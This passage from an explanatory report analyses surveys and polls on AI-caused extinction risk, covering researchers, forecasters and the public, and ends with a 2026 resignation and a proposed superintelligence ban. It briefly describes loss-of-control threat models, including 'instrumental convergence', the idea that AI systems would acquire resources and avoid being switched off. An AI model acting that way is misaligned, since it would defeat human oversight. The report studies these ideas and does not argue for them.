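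Answers to the second version suggest another explanation, that respondents did not think closely about the exact wording. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so this version should not produce a higher probability than the first, but its median was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version, so none of them could have noticed the inconsistency.

If we nevertheless take the medians at face value, they imply a 5% chance of the event within the contributor's window of 1,000 years. That chance must lie between the chance within 100 years and the chance at any time, and both medians were 5%. But this figure includes disempowerment, and the researchers were not asked about the next 1,000 years.

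### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected that some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build high-level machine intelligence.

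That assumption can inflate an estimate. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if people build such machines, and a 60% chance that they ever will. Her overall estimate of the risk from these machines is then 3%. Dietterich's point applies to the question about "extremely bad" effects, which was based on the assumption that the machines would be built. It doesn't apply to the three direct versions, which were about "future AI advances" without that condition and had medians at least as high.

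Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He complained that the questions encouraged baseless speculation because they did not specify how extinction would happen. Respondents with no mechanism in mind might overlook the practical obstacles that RAND identified, but a question about a single mechanism would have covered only one route to extinction.

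Some critics suspect that AI Impacts' funding from effective altruist organisations influenced the framing. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI-caused extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she adds that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders. She also says that much of the money goes to respondents, who receive about $50 each. The payments are meant to attract people who would otherwise ignore the survey.

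A more serious problem is that only 15% of those invited in 2023 responded, and self-selection can change the results a lot. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a similar question, the mean was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to come, though different wording and two years of AI progress may also have contributed to the difference.

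AI Impacts' invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

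That evidence doesn't address the opposite bias, in which people like Dietterich stay away because they disapprove of the questions. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though she doubts that it was so many. Suppose the 10% is right and all these people would have answered 0%. Out of every 100 people invited, 15 responded, 8.5 declined because of their opinions and 76.5 did not respond for other reasons. If the last group thinks like the respondents, the median for all 100 is at the

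(50 − 8.5) ÷ (15 + 76.5) ≈ 45th percentile

of the answers AI Impacts received. Grace reports that the answer at that point was still 5%. A much larger boycott by sceptics could lower the median, but there is no evidence of one.

Other gaps in the sample could bias the result in either direction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had not included the main conferences on AI ethics. Women were about a third less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment. The 2024 survey probably included too few researchers at leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it sampled. Some employees of these companies give high estimates in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really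 a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes one at Anthropic who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

### Are AI researchers any good at this?

Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and Grace agrees that their answers are only rough estimates. Expertise in building AI does not necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098, 56 years later than the equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence. The 2023 survey had the same kind of gap, and AI Impacts isn't sure why.

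The format of a question can matter even more. In their report on the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues describe giving some respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asking for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than answers to the usual question. People who write "5%" may therefore often mean something much smaller.

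Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and rounds to a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines also gave similar or slightly higher estimates than others, even though they'd had more time to notice that tiny probabilities were possible. These are good reasons not to dismiss the 5%, but they don't show which format produces more accurate answers.

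Grace said that researchers' general belief that the risk is not minuscule is more informative than the exact percentage, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. Even without an exact percentage, that belief shows that most of these researchers would not dismiss the contributor's premise about probability.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

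The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced much lower figures. Unlike AI Impacts, its organisers asked about extinction without including disempowerment, and they set three deadlines. These are the median estimates for extinction caused by AI:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

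The AI experts' estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times as high for 2100. Both groups clearly took the deadline into account, and considering all three dates made it easier for them to be consistent.

Judging roughly by how their medians rise, the AI experts expect more risk per year before 2050 than after it, while the superforecasters expect the opposite. The experts' median rises by about 0.054 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by 0.038 points a year between 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' median rises by 0.0015 points a year in the first period and 0.007 in the second.

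Even if the risk by 2100 is low, the risk over 1,000 years can be substantial. If the yearly risk from 2050 to 2100 continued until 3022, the total would be about 7% using the superforecasters' figures and 32% using the AI experts'. Neither group predicted that it would continue at that rate.

The tournament's short-term questions offer some check on these estimates. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for top school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several standard tests. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term questions that had come due, on AI and other subjects, and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that there was no clear link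 between a forecaster's accuracy and their estimate of existential risk.

These results weaken the case for trusting superforecasters over AI experts on this subject. But expecting faster progress would not be enough to bring the superforecasters' estimates in line with the experts'. Shifting their whole schedule ten years earlier raises their estimate for 2050 from 0.03% to about 0.1%, and for 2100 from 0.38% to about 0.45%. To reach the experts' 3%, they would also have to believe that advanced AI is more likely to kill everyone.

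In late spring 2026, the institute asked experts and forecasters about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people, or about 800 million. Most of humanity could survive such a catastrophe. Bloomberg called the institute's surveys the best attempt it knew of to predict such risks. Bloomberg itself concluded, as reported by Insider.gr, that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are still worryingly high.

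### Do researchers worry more about other harms?

Researchers who give extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about something else. In a University College London-led survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) asked an open question about respondents' main concern, and only 3% named existential risk, Portfolio reports. The survey was larger than any by AI Impacts, but its response rate was only 4%. Grace also criticises it for excluding about 20% of completed responses and not explaining clearly how the team chose whom to invite.

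The answers do not contradict AI Impacts' results. In the 2024 survey, 83% of researchers said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still name false information as her main concern, because she expects to see it every day.

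Most of the 2024 respondents also wanted more AI safety research (72% of those asked favoured more or much more), but they disagreed about slowing AI development. When asked which pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

Many researchers are both optimistic and worried. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. The question was not about extinction. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

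Specialists in AI risk have answered a different question, about the chance of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts with at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. They rated 24 kinds of risk anonymously, saw how others had reasoned and then revised their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged that 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 unless governments and companies take further measures.

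In this study, a "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. A million deaths would be one in 8,000 people worldwide, and a costly cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The researchers warn against adding up the probabilities because the categories overlap (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026).

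In October 2026, after AI Impacts' last survey, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about a shorter period. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Someone can find a danger very plausible and still think it unlikely, so the 30.4% is not an estimate of its probability.

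### Comparing the estimates

In the table, rows with the same letter cover similar outcomes and can be compared with some caution. A dash marks a row that cannot be compared with any other. Estimates in lettered rows are medians.

| Source and date | Sample | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 researchers | "Extremely bad" effect of high-level machine intelligence | No limit | 5% | A |
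| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 researchers | Similar, with different wording | No limit | 2% | A |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 researchers | Same as 2016 | No limit | 5% | A |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Same as 2016 | No limit | 5% | A |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% | B |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About a quarter of the 2,778 | The same, through loss of control | No limit | 10% | B |
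| AI Impacts, 2023 | About a quarter of the 2,778 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | B |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers in total | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% | B |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction (population below 5,000) | To 2100 | 0.38% | C |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction (population below 5,000) | To 2100 | 3% | C |
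| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 AI risk experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or similar | To 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | — |
| Pew, 2025 | AI experts | Positive effect on the United States | 20 years | 56% expect it | — |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | Over 4,000 researchers | Existential risk as main concern | None given | 3% name it | — |
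| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | Major risk from self-improving AI | 5 years | 30.4% find it very plausible | — |

The questions covered different outcomes, which could explain much of the gap between the AI researchers' 10% and the tournament's figures. Grace says it isn't clear how much of the researchers' probability is for literal extinction, and some evidence suggests the share is low. If it is a quarter, the share Greenblatt gave for AI takeovers, the researchers' estimate for extinction would be 2.5%, which is close to the AI experts' 3% but still more than six times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The questions also had different time horizons, and the tournament ended before ChatGPT was released, so the close match with the AI experts may be partly luck.

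Experts also disagree because they imagine different kinds of technology. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they broadly divide into those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Many knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

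The least concerned experts in Field's survey also tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning more might make them more worried, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. In the tournament, forecasters with opposing views spent months exchanging arguments, and their estimates of AI risk remained far apart, so unfamiliarity with the arguments probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

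## What does the public believe, and does it want action?

Many American voters think AI is likely to wipe out humanity, but very few consider it a top issue. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

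Pollsters can ask whether people worry about extinction, whether they think it likely, how important they consider it compared with other issues (its salience), and which policies they would support. Answers to these questions can differ widely without being inconsistent. For example, a voter who thinks extinction likely may believe that no politician can do anything about it, while a voter who thinks it very unlikely may still support safety tests because they would have no downside for her.

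### Why so few people make it a top issue

The Argument also reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did put AI in their top two. Among those who thought extinction likely, the share who called AI a top issue was therefore

2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7%

and among all other voters it was

(6 − 2) ÷ (100 − 27) ≈ 5%

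The published figures are rounded, so the 7% could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Still, voters who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as a top issue, and some who named it may have been thinking about jobs.

Saying these voters "don't care" is too strong, because someone who struggles to pay for rent and healthcare might care about AI and still rank it third. Coleman and colleagues likewise found that Americans ranked extinction below healthcare and poverty when they had to compare issues. The contributor's impression that outsiders don't take the risk seriously enough matches how people rank issues much better than what they say they believe.

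Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but didn't show beforehand how much ending it would hurt Republicans in 2022. The comparison is limited because voters couldn't respond after an extinction, so a smaller disaster would have to change their minds first. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis.

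Few Americans seemed to think much about the danger in daily life in 2023. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults that April and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects, while fewer than 10% worried a lot. People who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to worry more, and expecting extinction was less strongly linked to worry. The researchers suggest that people find losing a job easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

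More recent polls fit that explanation. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults between 31 March and 2 April and found that 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 63% who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing jobs. Of the 15 other harms on YouGov's list, the reinforcement of social biases drew the least concern, but 37% were still very concerned about it. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024.

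People also keep using the technology they fear. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo News. More than half thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. One person who gives up chatbots does almost nothing to lower the risk, so it is reasonable to fear AI and still use it, though the blog treats this as a puzzle. Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age might explain some of that gap, because adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned (60% and 30%).

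### From 4% to 73%, depending on the question

Some polls suggest that the public fears extinction, and others suggest that it doesn't. The table compares polls already mentioned with three others. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 Americans a list of possible causes of extinction. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name causes in their own words. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

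| Poll | What people were asked | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Pick the single most likely cause of extinction from a list | 4% chose AI |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Name three likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years | 9% named AI |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Pick up to three likely causes from a list | 16% chose AI |
| The Argument, US, June 2026 | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
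| YouGov, US, April 2026 | Are you concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 45% concerned |
| Yahoo and YouGov, US, October 2025 | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% at least somewhat likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | Are you concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |

Much of this spread has little to do with how dangerous people think AI is. People can be concerned about an event they think is unlikely, as a parent may be about a rare disease. Rethink Priorities notes that people who say they are concerned might mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Quinnipiac's wording makes it even easier to say yes, because a danger that "could potentially threaten" survival might never do so.

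When people pick causes of extinction from a list, they are comparing AI with other dangers. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Respondents could choose only three causes, so anyone who thought all three of these were likelier than AI could not also choose AI, no matter how likely they thought it was to cause extinction.

Fewer people mention AI when they have to think of it themselves. In 2023, about 17% of Britons chose it from a YouGov list, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted in a survey a year later. If anything, the unprompted share should have been higher, because most people in that survey gave three answers, while those who saw the list chose about two on average. The share naming climate change did rise, from 38% with the list to 58% without it. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI killing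 everyone until someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but fear looking silly.

The second explanation seems to account for only a small part of the effect, at least in the United States. People who hide an embarrassing belief may still attribute it to others. In its 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many Americans thought extinction by AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they believed it themselves. The gap could reflect some embarrassment, though people might also just overestimate how worried others are.

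The gap between The Argument's 27% and Yahoo's 53% is harder to explain, since both concern how likely AI is to end humanity. The Argument polled only registered voters. "Destroy humanity" might also suggest more outcomes than "go extinct", including the collapse of civilisation or permanent loss of control. In the Yahoo survey, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control, and some of them may have counted that as destroying humanity.

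Naming a cause can itself make people more concerned. In its April 2023 poll, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% were concerned. Later, 66% of the same sample were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. This is illogical, because the first question covered every cause, including nuclear weapons. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. When another YouGov survey asked about *a technology* ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned. That is slightly below the 45% for AI, though the difference could be chance.

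Answers to the concern question change little when the text before it changes. When YouGov first asked it in April 2023, respondents had just read about "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then ran a second poll that dropped this introduction and added the option of saying that it was impossible for AI to end humanity. Ten per cent chose that option, but 46% were concerned in both polls.

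Asking people for a percentage does not settle what they believe. Most have probably never worked out a figure before a pollster asks for one, so the form of the question can easily influence their answer. An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities found a median estimate of about 15% for extinction by AI before 2100, although the most common single answer was about 1%. That median is higher than the 10% that AI researchers gave in 2024 for extinction or permanent disempowerment with no deadline. It is also three times the median that Coleman and colleagues' sample gave in 2022 for extinction this century from *all* causes.

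### Ten years, fifty years and a thousand

People give higher estimates when the deadline is further away, as they should. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of Americans thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. When YouGov asked a similar question that month without a deadline, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Some of the difference between 22% and 44% may come from wording, because "somewhat likely" might sound weaker than "moderately likely".

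YouGov's April 2023 poll asked about human extinction within 1,000 years from any cause, but not from AI specifically. Fifty-one per cent thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next millennium, and 19% were unsure. Eighteen per cent thought it was likely to end within the next decade. If respondents were consistent, no more than 51% could have thought extinction by AI likely within 1,000 years, but their answers about nuclear weapons give reason to doubt that they were.

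Someone who thinks extinction is likely within 1,000 years need not be worried about it now. If she puts the chance at 50% and assumes the risk is the same every year, the chance in the next ten years is only about 0.7%. She could consistently say in one poll that AI will probably kill everyone and in another that it almost certainly won't in her lifetime. Someone who expects extinction within ten years has a much more urgent reason to care who wins the next election, but such people were fairly rare in 2023.

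### Did the warnings of September 2026 change minds?

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger of extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies called for slower AI development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, completed on 20 September, in which 69% had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown.

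Public First, a research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate risk. Politico added these together and reported that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. This doesn't show a rise from The Argument's 27% in June, because someone who sees a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity doesn't necessarily think it likely.

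Repeated questions are a better test of whether opinion changed, and they show little movement in the first few weeks. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%. That was the highest since the series began in March, but sampling error could easily explain the three-point rise if the August sample was about the same size as the latest one. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

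Neither of these questions was about extinction. YouGov's question about concern has the longest record on that subject. The share of people concerned was 46% in April 2023, and YouGov (2025) reports 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. By April 2026 it was 45%, about the same as at the start, after three years of rapid progress in AI.

American opinion on AI risk has begun to divide by politics. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. The rise among liberals is far too large to be chance, but comparing with 2023 cannot tell us how much of it came after the warnings. In a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (YouGov's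 *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)).

The partisan gap depends on the question too. In Politico's poll, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. When YouGov offered its list of causes in August 2025, 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. This may be because 56% of Democrats chose climate change as one of their three causes, while only 12% of Republicans did.

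### Outside the United States

Similar worries exist in other wealthy countries. Politico's survey also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that 55% to 65% of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 22% to 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent.

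Americans may be more likely than the others to hold the most extreme view. Across the six countries, an average of 12% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. If this is a simple average, the 17% in the United States implies an average of

(6 × 12 − 17) ÷ 5 = 11%

in the other five. The unprompted answers suggest a different order, though. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name three possible causes of extinction by 2100, about 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, compared with 7% of Americans. All these countries are rich Western democracies, and it would be unsafe to assume that people in India or Nigeria think the same.

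### How much action do people want?

Most Americans favour more control over AI, and did well before September 2026. In April 2023, shortly after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development, YouGov randomly gave each person one of three versions of a question about the pause. One had no arguments, one included only the letter's warning, and one added the critics' reply that AI research could bring enormous benefits. Rethink Priorities also mentioned both sides but offered a neutral answer. In 2026, Politico contrasted pausing with continuing to develop more powerful models for their benefits. The last column of the table leaves out people who were neutral or unsure.

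| Question | For a pause | Against | Share for a pause among those who took a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, 2023, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 2023, letter only | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 2023, letter and critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| Politico, 2026 | 48% | 31% | 61% |

The arguments made little difference in YouGov's experiment, so one-sided questions don't fully explain the support for a pause. Politico's figure may be lower because people find a six-month pause on some kinds of AI easier to accept than one without an end date, so it doesn't show that support has fallen. In the other five countries, as in the United States, more people favoured pausing than continuing, by roughly 45–51% to 31–40%.

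Support for a complete stop shrinks when people can choose a milder option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until it is proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. A halt probably isn't the first choice of many people who would accept one when a pollster proposes it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a mid-September poll, also concludes that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

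Rules for AI companies are more popular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slow development, and 9% were opposed. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the American advocacy group Demand Progress, reports that 76% of 2,000 adults thought companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. In the published results, that question comes after one about AI being used to build biological and nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. If people answered in that order, the reminder may have raised support. But Quinnipiac, which has no obvious stake in the result, found even more support for the standards it asked about, so Demand Progress's sponsorship is unlikely to explain most of the 76%.

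Small differences between surveys still affect the results. Early in 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour. Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question three months later, and 70% were in favour. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which might be expected to increase support for regulation rather than reduce it. The gap could also be due to differences in who took part or to news about AI in the intervening months.

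Much of this support doesn't depend on fear of extinction. In YouGov's poll of April 2026, 75% wanted more regulation of AI but only 45% were concerned about it ending the human race, so at least 30% of adults wanted more regulation without having that concern. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% were more concerned about the agents. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll published in early October. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A government could therefore satisfy many voters with laws on jobs and deepfakes without addressing the danger of extinction.

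People seem willing to make some sacrifices for AI safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than for the United States to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% said the opposite. But in Politico's poll, nearly half of Trump's voters said the country shouldn't fall behind in AI even if staying ahead requires taking risks. Voters who agree on the need for safety may therefore disagree about a law that would help China catch up.

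Few poll questions describe a law in enough detail to reveal such disagreements. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, made a similar point about the magazine's finding that voters would support a universal basic income if AI caused mass unemployment, noting that some might have in mind $15,000 a year and others $50,000. "Independent safety standards" could mean a checklist that companies complete in an afternoon or a licensing requirement that keeps a profitable model off the market for years. A legislator can't infer from 86% support for the phrase how many voters would accept the licensing requirement.

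## Have governments and AI companies treated it as a priority?

By the end of 2026, a British prime minister had made human control of AI the main aim of Britain's coming G20 presidency, and the chief executives of two leading AI companies had proposed limits on their own technology. Many powerful people now talk about the risk seriously, but most of the laws they have passed and the money they have spent still fit the contributor's impression from 2022 that outsiders do not take it seriously enough.

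### What people have signed

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published its one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May 2023, almost exactly a year after Johnston's thread. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing required little of them, because they promised no action and set no deadline.

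The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The heads of the three companies did not sign. The introduction mentioned lost jobs, lost freedoms and national security as well as extinction, so a signature doesn't show which of these worried the signer most.

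### A resignation in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left his research job at Anthropic because he no longer thought anyone could develop AI safely. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", Common Dreams reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

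Hubinger's estimate is unusually specific because it covers only extinction and has a deadline. Axios also quotes Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, which is for extinction but has no date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is quoted as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction by AI by 2100. Hubinger's figure is more than three times as high, for a much shorter period.

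Many people took Coxon's post for marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors might pay more for a company whose product sounds powerful enough to end the world. But the post also admitted that the company had no plan for controlling the product, so marketing seems an unlikely motive. Coxon had even less reason to help the share price if, as NDTV reported, he left before his equity vested. Axios notes that influential people in the field had been giving similar estimates for years.

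It is harder to explain why people who believe this keep building AI. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, gave two reasons: commercial incentives, and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build it first. Suppose five companies each believe that the risk is 10% if they all continue, 11% if only theirs stops and a more careless rival takes its place, and 2% if they all stop until they know how to make the systems safe. As long as the others continue, each company would think it lowers the risk by continuing too, though all five would prefer to stop together.

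A company that reasons this way will behave like one that only wants money until someone proposes a rule that binds everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested such a rule, "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development. Scientific American said the proposal had few specifics, though the company offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

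Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind software engineer who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present path.

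The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. After that, companies would need the department's approval to deploy advanced models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

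*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The first definition could cover existing AI models, since they already outperform most people on many tests and a court would have to decide how many tasks make a "broad range". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The objection has some basis. In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors justified the ban partly by citing that summer's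 hacking incidents, which involved existing models.

The second definition is closer to the argument that AI could cause extinction, but regulators would find it difficult to apply because they would have to judge whether a system could overthrow a government and could not safely test this directly.

A ban in one country would also give little protection against extinction if another country built the same system. The bill therefore directs the United States to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

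Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and at the end of November it was still in committee. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections. But pending bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again. If it passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

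In the elections, voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure rather than concern about extinction.

### What the rules already require

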